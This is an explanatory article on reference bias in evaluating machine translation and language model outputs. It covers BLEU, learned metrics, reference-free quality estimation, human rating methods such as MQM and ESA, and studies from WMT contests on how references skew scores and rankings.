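# Reference Bias in Evaluating Language Model Outputs, and Whether Reference-Free Quality Estimation Can Reduce It

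## What does it mean to score a model's output against a reference?

Reference-based evaluation measures the quality of machine-generated text by comparing it with a reference, a text that people already accept as correct. Machine translation researchers have relied on it since the early 2000s, and developers of question-answering systems use a version of it whenever they check a model's replies against an answer key. The method is cheap and easy to repeat. But nearly every sentence has more than one good translation, and many questions have more than one good answer, while the evaluator usually has only one of them. A correct output that resembles the reference can therefore outscore an equally correct output that doesn't, an effect called reference bias. One proposed remedy is quality estimation (QE), which scores an output without a reference.

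In translation, the source is the text a system has to translate, such as the German sentence *Der Vertrag läuft Ende März aus*. The reference is a professional translator's version, "The contract expires at the end of March", and the output is what the system produces, for example "The agreement runs out in late March". In question answering, the source is the question, such as "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?", the reference is the stored answer, "Mary Shelley", and the output might be "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". Both outputs are right, but a program that accepted only outputs identical to the reference would reject them.

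Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, define a reference as a text that one can consider correct, for instance because a person wrote or validated it. Other texts may be just as correct. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that the set of correct translations is large and usually unknown. A reference can also be produced partly or entirely by machine. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main contests for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. The test file for its latest metrics contest (WMT, 2026) has separate labels for human translations, machine translations that a person corrected, and machine-generated references.

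### From counting words to asking a language model

The oldest family of automatic scores counts the words that an output shares with the reference. *BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) introduced the best-known of these scores, on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it counts how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. Each n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", an output consisting of "the" seven times therefore scores two out of seven for single words, instead of the seven out of seven it would get without this limit.

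Very short outputs could still do well on these four fractions, p₁ to p₄, by leaving things out. So Papineni and colleagues multiply their geometric mean by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ log p₁ + ¼ log p₂ + ¼ log p₃ + ¼ log p₄)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

In the second line, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output. "The agreement runs out in late March" shares two of its seven words with the reference but no two-word run, so p₂ is zero and the whole score is zero. "The contract expires at the end of May" shares seven of eight words, six of seven pairs, five of six triples and four of five runs of four. The lengths match, so BP is 1 and the score is the fourth root of one half, about 0.84, even though the translation gets the month wrong. A single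 sentence is an unfair test, because BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where the program adds up the counts over all sentences before dividing and zeros are rare.

A related metric, chrF, compares runs of characters instead of words, so "expire" earns partial credit against "expires". BERTScore compares embeddings. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) explains that BERTScore softly aligns the words of the output with those of the reference by the similarity of their embeddings, then computes precision, recall and a combination of the two. This means "agreement" can earn credit against "contract". Neither metric uses the source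 text.

Learned metrics are trained to predict human ratings. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) passed the source, the output and the reference separately through a multilingual language model to get one vector for each. They multiplied the output's vector element by element with the source's and with the reference's, and took the absolute differences between the same pairs. A small neural network received these four results, along with the output's and the reference's own vectors, and was trained to reduce the squared error between its prediction and a human rating. It did not receive the source's own vector, which shows that a metric can use all three texts without treating them equally. Rei and colleagues had tried adding that vector, but it barely helped, and they reasoned that the most important information came from the reference.

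Hybrid metrics use the source, the output and the reference together. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) counts COMET, xCOMET and MetricX among them. xCOMET also predicts where the errors are in the output, and it can run without a reference, as it does in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026). MetricX's developers built the 2025 version by fine-tuning Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on WMT's human ratings from 2015 to 2023. They entered it in the WMT contest both with and without references.

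Quality estimation (QE) scores an output without a reference. CometKiwi, for example, was trained on the same human ratings as the 2022 version of COMET but takes only the source and the output as input. For the *Frankenstein* question, a QE score would have to be based only on the question and the reply.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. In 2025, WMT's organisers sent one prompt template to 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, with no fine-tuning, worked examples or reference. The prompt can also include a reference, and one team that year entered a judge built on OpenAI's o3 both with and without one. Older metrics remain in use alongside newer ones. The baselines that WMT listed for 2026 include BLEU and chrF as well as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

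| Family | Examples | Texts it takes in | Learns from human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or character overlap | BLEU, chrF | output, reference | no |
| Embedding similarity | BERTScore | output, reference | no |
| Hybrid metric | COMET, xCOMET, MetricX | source, output, reference | yes |
| Quality estimation | CometKiwi | source, output | usually |
| LLM judge | GPT-4.1 with a grading prompt | source, output, sometimes reference | not necessarily |

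### Human ratings as the yardstick

Researchers test an automatic score by comparing it with human judgement. Human raters of translations look mainly at adequacy (how fully the output preserves the meaning of the source) and fluency (how grammatical and natural it is in the target language). Two rating methods dominate at WMT.

The first, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), derives a score from a list of errors. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators highlight every error with the whole document in view, and give each one a category (such as accuracy, fluency or terminology) and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one adds 1, and a punctuation slip that leaves the meaning intact adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to annotate scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per passage, so the total ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25. Writing "May" instead of "March" would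 add 5 points as a major accuracy error, while "The agreement runs out in late March" should add none.

MQM is slow and needs trained specialists. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lighter method, ESA, in which annotators mark each faulty stretch of text as minor or major, without categorizing the error, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the final score more consistent. In one of the paper's examples, the source reads "I've entered the burrata dimension" and the German output uses a verb for entering data. The mistake also affects the auxiliary verb, so it appears as two marked spans, yet the passage still gets 70. A formula that deducts points for each marked span would have penalized the mistake twice. It would also penalize a long passage more than a short one with the same density of errors. For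 these reasons, ESA uses the annotator's own number as the score.

WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for the other two. For 2026 it moved to contrastive ESA, in which annotators see three outputs at once. In both ESA and MQM, annotators judge the output against the source. Raters who worked from the reference might pick up the same bias that their ratings are used to detect, and WMT still used such raters for translations into English in 2020.

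### Measuring agreement with people

Segment-level evaluation measures how well a metric agrees with human raters about which translations of the same passage are better. (A segment used to be one sentence, but in WMT's recent data it is several.) System-level evaluation measures how well they agree about which translation systems are better overall, usually by averaging each system's segment scores. A metric can agree with raters about systems but not about individual passages, because its errors on passages may cancel out in the average.

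For systems, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, introduced. Suppose the human ratings put system A ahead of system B. To see how easily chance could produce that lead, the evaluator swaps the two systems' scores at random, passage by passage, a thousand times over, and notes how often the shuffled lead is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value. Near 0 it means that A is clearly better, near 1 that B is, and around 0.5 that the two are level. The evaluator repeats the procedure with the metric's scores, and for this pair of systems the metric earns

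1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

The final score is the average over all pairs. If the human p-value for a pair is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.45, the metric scores 0.57 on that pair. Plain pairwise accuracy, the older measure, would give it a full point because the metric still scores A higher. A metric that rated every pair of systems as tied would score at least about 0.5 on each pair, so an average near 0.5 is poor.

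Ties make it difficult to compare metrics with human raters at segment level. Good systems often produce several error-free translations of the same passage, and human raters give them all the same score, but a metric that outputs long decimals almost never does. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, count a pair of translations as correct if the metric and the human raters put them in the same order or both call it a tie. They then calibrate the metric by choosing a threshold below which a difference in its scores counts as a tie. Say three translations have MQM penalties of 0, 0 and 5, and a metric gives them 0.91, 0.89 and 0.70. The metric gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold, and all three with a threshold of 0.05.

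The procedure picks the threshold that gives each metric its best result on the test data, which inflates the scores but gives every metric the same advantage. The measure also has a high baseline. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, human raters scored 53% of the pairs as ties, so a metric that called every pair a tie would have scored about 0.53.

### Bias, noise and plain mistakes

Reference bias is a systematic (not random) gain or loss in score that comes from how closely an output resembles the reference rather than from its quality. Papineni and colleagues knew that wording could lower a good translation's score. For example, BLEU heavily penalizes an output with the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia". They expected such losses to cancel out between systems, because BLEU scores all systems the same way and the references come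 from several translators with different styles.

Where those conditions hold, the losses are noise. Some passages lower one system's score and some lower the other's, and the difference shrinks as the test set grows. But suppose human raters find two systems equally good, and one follows the source's word order, as the reference translator did, while the other recasts sentences freely. The first scores slightly higher on most passages, so a larger test set only makes its false lead look more certain. The metric's p-value moves towards 0, while the p-value from the human ratings stays around 0.5.

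A metric can agree well with human raters on average and still have reference bias, because it can order most pairs of systems correctly while misranking the same kind of system every time. Detecting the bias requires measuring how far scores diverge from human ratings for particular kinds of output, or changing the reference while holding the output fixed.

Reference bias can occur even when the reference is correct. "The contract expires at the end of March" is a flawless translation, yet the late-March version got a BLEU score of zero against it. An incorrect reference is a separate problem. If the translator had written "at the end of May", outputs would have scored higher for repeating the mistranslation, and correcting the reference would have fixed this. Both problems can occur together, and it is impossible to tell from a low score alone which of them caused it.

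### What depends on the score

People make many decisions using automatic scores before any human rater sees an output. Gain and colleagues observe that machine translation papers generally prefer reference-based metrics and use QE only when no reference is available, so published claims of progress tend to rest on reference-based scores. At WMT in 2025, the organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems' translations would go into the data for testing evaluators, with slight priority for small, open-weight systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which gave participants automatic results ahead of the human ones, warns that its ranking might favour systems that generate several candidate translations and use a metric to pick among them. The later human ranking took precedence over that one, but a developer comparing two models in routine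 work usually has no human ranking to wait for.

Scores also shape the models themselves. Ito and colleagues describe how developers use reference-free metrics to re-rank a model's candidate outputs, to filter its training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn higher scores. A reference-based score can also serve as the reward where references exist. If that score favours one translator's habits, training will push the model towards those habits even if they don't improve its translations.

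## Why does one reference favour some outputs over others?

Reference bias starts with the translator's choice of words. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote." One system outputs "On Monday, after the vote, the minister stepped down", which is correct. Another outputs "The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote", which gets the day wrong. A simplified version of BLEU measures the share of each output's words, and of its pairs of neighbouring words, that also occur in the reference. It ignores case, punctuation and the brevity penalty.

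The correct output matches the reference on seven of its nine words, all except "stepped" and "down", and on five of its eight word pairs. The wrong output matches on seven of eight words and five of seven pairs, because only "Sunday" and the two pairs containing it differ from the reference. The wrong output therefore scores higher on both measures, 0.88 to 0.78 for words and 0.71 to 0.63 for pairs.

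If the translator had instead written "On Monday, after the vote, the minister stepped down", the order would change:

| Output | Reference: "The minister resigned on Monday…" | Reference: "On Monday, after the vote…" |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday, after the vote, the minister stepped down | 7/9 words, 5/8 pairs | 9/9 words, 8/8 pairs |
| The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote | 7/8 words, 5/7 pairs | 6/8 words, 3/7 pairs |
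| The minister resigned on Monday after the vote | 8/8 words, 7/7 pairs | 7/8 words, 5/7 pairs |

The perfect scores in the table come from a sentence matching itself. But with the new reference, the other correct sentence, "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote", also scores well above the wrong one. It gets 7/8 and 5/7, the same scores the wrong output got with the old reference.

The full BLEU formula, which also counts runs of three and four words, gives the correct output 0.51 and the wrong one 0.50 against the original reference. The correct output scores higher only because the wrong day breaks four of the other output's five four-word runs. A slightly freer paraphrase would have scored below the wrong output.

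### When the advantage doesn't average out

One sentence proves little, and BLEU's designers counted on test sets large enough for lucky and unlucky wordings to cancel out. A simple model shows when they will:

score = quality + system-specific term + noise

Noise is whatever varies unpredictably from passage to passage, such as whether the translator happened to write "resigned" or "stepped down". The system-specific term stays the same for a system across the whole test set, for instance because its usual word order matches the translator's. Let Q be a system's true average quality, in the same units as the score, b its system-specific term and e its average noise. The gap between the average scores S of systems A and B is then

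S(A) − S(B) = [Q(A) − Q(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

If the passages are independent and the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of σ per passage, the last bracket has a standard deviation of σ/√n over n passages. It shrinks towards zero as the test set grows, but the other two brackets stay the same. So if A is the better system, a large enough test set will still put B ahead whenever

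b(B) − b(A) > Q(A) − Q(B)

The ranking reverses when B's advantage from the reference is larger than A's advantage in quality. If A is better by 1 point, the reference favours B by 2 points, and σ is 20, then B's expected lead is 1 point. A larger test set makes this wrong ranking more likely because it reduces the noise. With 100 passages, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and A still comes out ahead about 31% of the time if the noise follows a normal distribution. With 2,500 passages, the standard deviation is 0.4 and A comes out ahead less than 1% of the time.

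Only the difference between the two b terms affects the ranking. A reference that lowers every system's score by 5 points doesn't change the order. A 2-point advantage doesn't change the order of systems that are 10 points apart, but it can determine which of two nearly equal systems ranks higher.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much of a metric's error is systematic in this way. They took 261 systems that translated into English for WMT between 2016 and 2019, and compared 1,324 pairs of systems from the same year and language pair. BLEU disagreed with human ratings about which system was better on 14.1% of pairs. Using repeated resampling, they attributed about 12.7 percentage points of that to bias, meaning pairs that BLEU would still get wrong with an unlimited test set and perfectly reliable ratings. The choice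 of test passages and the noise in the human ratings contributed less than one point each. BERTScore disagreed with the ratings on 10.2% of pairs, and bias accounted for 8.6 points of that. These bias figures include all consistent mistakes, not only those caused by the reference.

A biased metric can still be a better choice than human ratings. Wei and Jia treat human ratings as unbiased but highly variable, because each evaluation collects a limited number. When raters gave few judgements, or when two systems were close in quality, some metrics identified the better system more often than the raters did.

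Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, estimated the system-specific term for individual systems, using xCOMET's scores for 15 Chinese–English systems from WMT's 2023 contest. They fitted a single curve to the data from all the systems to convert any xCOMET score into the average MQM score that raters gave to outputs with that xCOMET score. Then they compared the average of each system's converted scores with its actual average MQM score. The converted average was 0.82 MQM points too low for Lan-BridgeMT, which the raters ranked first, and 2.0 points too high for NLLB-Greedy, which they ranked last. xCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th instead of 15th.

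To check that this wasn't chance, von Däniken and colleagues split each system's ratings into random halves and treated the halves as separate systems. The deviations of these artificial systems never spanned more than 0.68 points, compared with 2.82 for the real ones. But part of the spread comes from the method, because a curve fitted to imperfect scores pulls its predictions towards the middle. It therefore tends to underrate the best systems and overrate the worst, whatever the metric. This can't explain the changes in rank, which also appear in the raw xCOMET scores.

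Metrics that don't use a reference also treated systems unequally, so the reference can't explain everything. On the same data, the reference-free metric prismSrc had the largest spread of any metric (4.61 points), and GEMBA-MQM, a prompted LLM judge that is also reference-free, had the smallest (1.58). Reference bias is only the part of the system-specific term that comes from the reference.

### Where the advantage comes from

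The most basic cause is that a translator must choose one wording out of many. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, compared four professional teams' English translations of 919 Chinese news sentences. They used Meteor, a score from 0 to 1 that counts similar words in a similar order and gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases. The average similarity was only 0.33, although all four teams had followed the same guidelines, which stressed faithfulness to the source.

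Differences like these are mostly noise if each translator's choices are unrelated to the systems, but they consistently favour a system that shares the translator's habits. For example, if the reference translator always keeps the date at the end of the sentence, a system that does the same will score slightly higher on every sentence with a date.

Ambiguity in the source has a similar effect. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. A translator might keep the ambiguity, or might choose Mohan because of personal preference or because the target language requires it. If the translator chooses Mohan, an output that keeps the ambiguity or chooses Ravi is just as faithful to the source but matches the reference less well. Grammatical gender often forces such a choice. The English "my friend" has to become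 either *amigo* or *amiga* in Spanish, and if the source doesn't indicate the friend's gender, both are acceptable. A system that defaults to masculine forms will then score higher whenever the translator had the same default.

References also contain errors. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports them in 19% to 87% of segments, depending on the language pair. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) mentions a research team that ordered new translations of WMT's Chinese texts in 2018 because it doubted the quality of the existing ones. An error that no system repeats may lower every score by a similar amount without changing the ranking, but an error that only one system repeats distorts the ranking.

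Post-edited references favour a particular system more directly. Someone who corrects a machine translation tends to leave acceptable wording alone, so the reference keeps much of the system's phrasing. The reference in the opening example could easily have been made this way. A translator who corrected "The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote" would have changed one word, and the uncorrected output would have scored higher than a correct translation from another system. The system whose output the translator started from has an advantage unless every system gets its own post-edited reference.

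### What happened when linguists rewrote the references

Human translators often keep the source language's word order and sentence structure, choose words under its influence, and simplify. Linguists call the resulting style translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, argued that references in this style lead to higher scores for systems that also translate literally, and lower scores for systems whose output reads more like text originally written in the target language.

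To test this, they ordered new references from a translation service for the 1,997 sentences in the English–German part of WMT's 2019 contest. Ten linguists translated the sentences without dictionaries or machine translation. Other linguists then paraphrased these translations and WMT's own. In a trial with 100 sentences, a simple request to paraphrase had led to only minor changes, so the final instructions were to change each sentence as much as possible without altering its meaning. The linguists were told to note the key concepts, write their version without looking at the original, start at a different point in the sentence and use as many synonyms as they could.

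One of the sentences is the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". A typical German translation keeps the English order, with the bells first and the churches second. One paraphrase begins with the problems in Harlem's churches and then presents the silent bells as their result. Across the test set, the paraphrases departed further from the source's word order than either set of ordinary translations did.

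Human raters judged the paraphrases slightly less adequate than the translations they came from. WMT's reference averaged 85.3 out of 100 and its paraphrase 81.8. Yet BLEU agreed better with human judgement when it used the paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the 22 systems in the 2019 contest, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.79. If there are no ties, this means BLEU put about 90% of pairs in the same order as the human raters, up from 86%. On data from the 2018 contest, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.91. BERTScore's correlation also rose, from 0.78 to 0.82 in 2019, so comparing embeddings instead of exact words did not remove the problem.

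The 22 systems varied widely in quality, which makes a fairly high correlation easy to get. The choice of reference mattered more among the best systems. Raters ranked Facebook's system first and one from Microsoft Research Asia fourth. With WMT's reference, the Microsoft system had the highest BLEU score, at 46.0, and Facebook's came sixth, at 43.6. With the paraphrase, Facebook's came first, at 15.1, and the Microsoft system scored 14.2.

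Scores fell so far because the paraphrases share few runs of words with any system's output, but the remaining matches were more informative. For Facebook's system, the four-token run that matched the original reference most often, 28 times, was the German for "he said" between a comma and a full stop. The most frequent matches with the paraphrased references included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and a phrase about a 7.5-magnitude earthquake. These are part of the content, whereas an output gets the "he said" matches largely by following the English sentence structure.

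Freitag and colleagues also looked at three systems designed to differ in style. The first learned only from existing sentences and their translations. The second also learned from back-translated data, which is ordinary German text paired with a model's English translation, so it saw German that wasn't originally a translation. The third used automatic post-editing, in which a separate model rewrites the output as more natural German.

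| | Translation pairs only | Automatic post-editing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adequacy rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU with WMT's reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU with its paraphrase | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Raters scored the back-translation system 3.3 points higher than the one trained only on translation pairs, but BLEU with the ordinary reference scored it 1.5 points lower. The model predicts this reversal when the gap in b exceeds the gap in quality. Both rows of BLEU scores are for the same outputs, so the change in order can only have come from the reference. Choosing the more adequate of the two ordinary translations for each sentence produced a reference that raters scored higher (92.8), but BLEU still ranked the three systems wrongly with it.

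Only 0.4 points separate the first system from the last under the paraphrased reference, and the paper gives no significance test for the differences. Paraphrased references may also be biased towards free translation, which would favour the two systems that produce natural German. But they also made BLEU agree more closely with the raters on the ordinary contest entries, which a bias towards freer systems wouldn't do unless those systems also tended to be better. Freitag and colleagues wonder whether earlier researchers rejected techniques that improved translation because they lowered BLEU scores.

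They also suspect that raters find a literal translation easier to judge because its structure follows the source. If so, human ratings may slightly favour literal translations too.

### Do references sway human raters too?

WMT and other evaluation campaigns have often shown raters a reference in place of the source. This is practical because the raters then need to know only the target language. But it relies on them to recognize, as BLEU can't, that "stepped down" is another way of saying "resigned".

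Fomicheva and Specia tested that assumption on 100 Chinese–English outputs. They picked sentences for which the output's similarity to the four human translations varied most, so that any bias would be more likely to show. Twenty English speakers rated how much of the reference's meaning each output expressed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. Another five raters, who knew both languages, judged the same outputs against the Chinese source.

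If the reference sways raters, two people with the same reference should agree more than two people with different ones, and they did, slightly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.197 for pairs with the same reference, 0.163 for pairs with different ones, and 0.190 for the bilingual raters. The groups' average scores for the same outputs ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters, and recommended judging outputs against the source.

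In one of their examples, a system had produced "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters gave it 3.4 on average when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, not everything is up to you to decide." The second reference leaves open that some things are up to you, which the system's sentence rules out. Raters who gave the lower scores may therefore have been responding to a real difference in meaning. If so, the fault lies with the reference rather than with the raters' ability to see past wording.

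A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-analysed the data and disagreed. The original conclusion relied on the confidence intervals for the two kappa averages not overlapping, but Ma and colleagues found the intervals too narrow. The interval labelled 99% covered far less than 99% of the resampled results. The resampling had also used small samples drawn without replacement, and the released code drew only 50 of them. With the standard procedure (1,000 full-size samples, drawn with replacement), the intervals overlapped. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two averages are equal, but a second check also failed to support the original conclusion. Kappa differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a same-reference pair and a different-reference pair, and in 12% of comparisons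 within each kind of pair.

Ma and colleagues were less convincing about the average scores, which the choice of reference probably did affect. The four group averages spanned 0.76 points. Ma and colleagues observed that individual raters who shared a reference could differ by more, up to 0.97, but an average over five people should vary less than individuals do. Within the four groups, individual raters' averages spanned about 0.8 points on average. By a rough calculation, that much variation would make the averages of four such groups span only about 0.3 points by chance.

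Resemblance to the reference doesn't explain the difference in scores between groups well, though. The group that gave the highest average score, 2.74, saw the reference that matched the outputs least by BLEU. The references may have differed in how much they expressed or how accurately they expressed it.

Ma and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which didn't depend on agreement between raters. They looked for outputs that scored too high because they resembled the reference, or too low because they didn't. To get a second score for comparison, they had professional translators post-edit each output, with access to the source but not the reference, and measured the output against its correction. The translators changed only what they thought needed fixing and otherwise kept the output's wording, so an output isn't penalized for legitimate differences in wording. For the same reason,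 a reference made by post-editing one system's output is unfair when used to judge other systems.

Crowd workers rated each output against the ordinary reference and, separately, against a corrected version of the output itself, with at least 15 ratings per output each time. If references biased raters, accurate outputs with unusual wording would score high against their corrections and low against the ordinary reference, but almost none did. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for the same 100 Chinese–English outputs and 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU's correlations with the correction-based scores were only 0.399 and 0.588, respectively.

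Two outputs stood out, but neither showed that raters had penalised wording alone. In one case, the reference contained an error. In the other, the source was "A straightforward man", which the system translated as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man) and the translator as *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Both are defensible, but they mean different things. As in the "Ravi told Mohan" example, even a fair-minded rater without the source couldn't tell from the reference that the system's reading was also valid.

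Later papers give conflicting accounts of this study's findings. Kim and colleagues say it extended Fomicheva and Specia's result by finding stronger bias and lower agreement among annotators who saw poor references. But the study found "no significant evidence of reference bias", and neither of its parts compared good references with poor ones. Gain and colleagues describe the study correctly.

One limit of the finding is that the outputs were poor by today's standards. In Fomicheva and Specia's experiment, no group's average reached 3 out of 5. When outputs range from nonsense to nearly correct, quality accounts for most of the variation in scores, so a small effect of wording would barely lower the correlation. Ma and colleagues also compared passages rather than systems. A consistent half-point advantage for one system could go unnoticed in a scatter plot of 100 outputs and still change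 which of two good systems ranks higher.

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, examined such a case. In the 2019 contest, raters had found no significant difference between Facebook's German–English system and a professional translation. They had used a second professional translation as the reference for judging both. Toral used BLEU to measure how similar the three texts were. The system's output scored 35.9 against the reference, while the two human translations scored only 21.9 against each other. If raters favoured whatever resembled the reference, the human translation was at a disadvantage.

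Toral then had two translators and one non-translator rank all three texts for 317 sentences, with the German source and its context in view. Both translators preferred the human translation to the system's output, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%, with the rest tied. They also preferred it to the reference, which was another human translation, and their rankings showed no significant difference between the reference and the system's output. WMT had apparently used the weaker of its two human translations to judge the better one. Toral concluded that reference bias seemed to have played a role in the result.

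The reference may have affected the result, but the new evaluation also brought in professional translators, gave raters more context and asked for rankings instead of scores. The non-translator, who also worked without a reference, preferred the system to the better human translation by 66% to 19%. This is only one person, but it suggests that the raters' expertise could account for much of the change. The English–Russian result suggests the same. WMT's raters, who had not used a reference for that pair, had also found a system level with a human translator, and Toral's raters again preferred the human.

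Toral recommends avoiding references in human evaluation where possible. Läubli and colleagues, citing a 2018 comparison by Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues, likewise report that judging against the source gives more reliable results overall but requires bilingual raters.

If references sway raters, researchers can also underestimate a metric's bias. Wei and Jia assumed that human ratings were unbiased, but in the years they studied, WMT's raters used references to judge translations into English. If a reference swayed the raters and BLEU in the same direction, Wei and Jia's analysis would have counted the shared mistake as agreement, and BLEU's true bias would be larger than 12.7 points.

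## Do reference-based scores penalise language models in practice?

Human raters now often score language models' translations above the human reference. Reference-based metrics rank some of these models lower than raters do. But in the English–Czech part of WMT's 2025 contest, a metric that uses no reference ranked the same models just as low, so the reference is unlikely to be the main cause of the low rankings there.

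### Where human references rank

In WMT's MQM campaigns, raters score the human reference the same way they score system outputs. Kim and colleagues used these ratings to audit the references from 2022 to 2024. The scores are penalties, so lower is better. Two of the English–German test sets had two rated references each.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of reference | Reference's MQM penalty | Best system's penalty | Reference segments with an error |
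|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 (Online-W) | 30.3% and 35.6% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 (Online-W) | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 (Lan-Bridge) | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 (GPT-4) | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 (GPT-4) | 30.2% |
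| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 (Lan-BridgeMT) | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 (Dubformer) | 41.9% and 47.6% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 (GPT-4) | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 (Claude 3.5) | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of the six pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The trend is less certain than it looks from these counts, because only English–German appears in all three years. The gaps in 2024 are also small. A minor error takes one point off the score, so the Japanese–Chinese gap of 0.13 equals about one minor error per eight passages.

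The share of segments with errors is little help in judging whether a reference is better than the systems. The English–Chinese reference had errors in 86.2% of its segments and still ranked first. Three raters marked each passage in that campaign, which gave them more chances to find errors, and they found many in the systems' output too. Kim and colleagues accept that the percentages partly reflect how strictly raters annotate.

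WMT's own 2024 results were more favourable to human translators. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed the human reference in the winning cluster for seven of 11 language pairs. A cluster is a group of systems that the ratings can't reliably separate, so a reference can be in the winning cluster without having the best average. The ranking also depends on the rating method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined part of the 2024 data and found that ESA scores put seven of eight systems in a single cluster, while MQM gave a different ranking. In that paper's own evaluation, the systems surpassed the human reference on accuracy.

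By 2025, references were in the top cluster for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The Icelandic reference scored 87.5 out of 100, about ten points more than the best system, but the Russian one scored 70.5, behind nine systems. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83.4. Ten systems scored higher than the Chinese reference. Different agencies translated the test sets, and the organisers had picked difficult texts for three of the domains.

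Raters' tastes may also have lowered the references' scores. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-annotated 40 documents. The official raters had given GPT-4.1 93.8 and the human translation 86.8 on these documents, while the researcher gave them 82.8 and 86.9. The researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 1% in GPT-4.1's. Language models can write idiomatically too, since GemTrans, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, had the highest share, at 5.7%. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that raters who look mainly for errors can miss part of what a good translator contributes.

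### What happens when the system is better than the reference

A score that measures similarity to a reference can't show that an output is better than the reference, because the reference would get the top score. An output that corrects an error in the reference also becomes less similar to it. But this doesn't necessarily reverse a ranking, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose each passage offers one chance to make an error, and a metric gives a point whenever the output and the reference made the same choice. The reference is wrong in a share r of passages and the system in a share s. Their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they make the same mistake with probability m. The expected share of matches is then

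M = (1 − r)(1 − s) + r·s·m

Suppose a reference is wrong in 45 of 100 passages, roughly the rate for English–German in 2024. If system A is wrong in 30 passages and system B in 10, both are better than the reference. When m is one half, A matches the reference in about 45 passages and B in about 52. B still scores higher, but its lead is 6.5 passages instead of the 20 it would be if the reference were always right.

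A flawed reference therefore makes real differences in quality look smaller, so a smaller advantage in wording can outweigh them. The ranking can also reverse if the errors aren't independent. If the reference also made all 30 of A's errors, A would match it 85 times and beat B easily. A system trained on translations with the same faults could gain this way.

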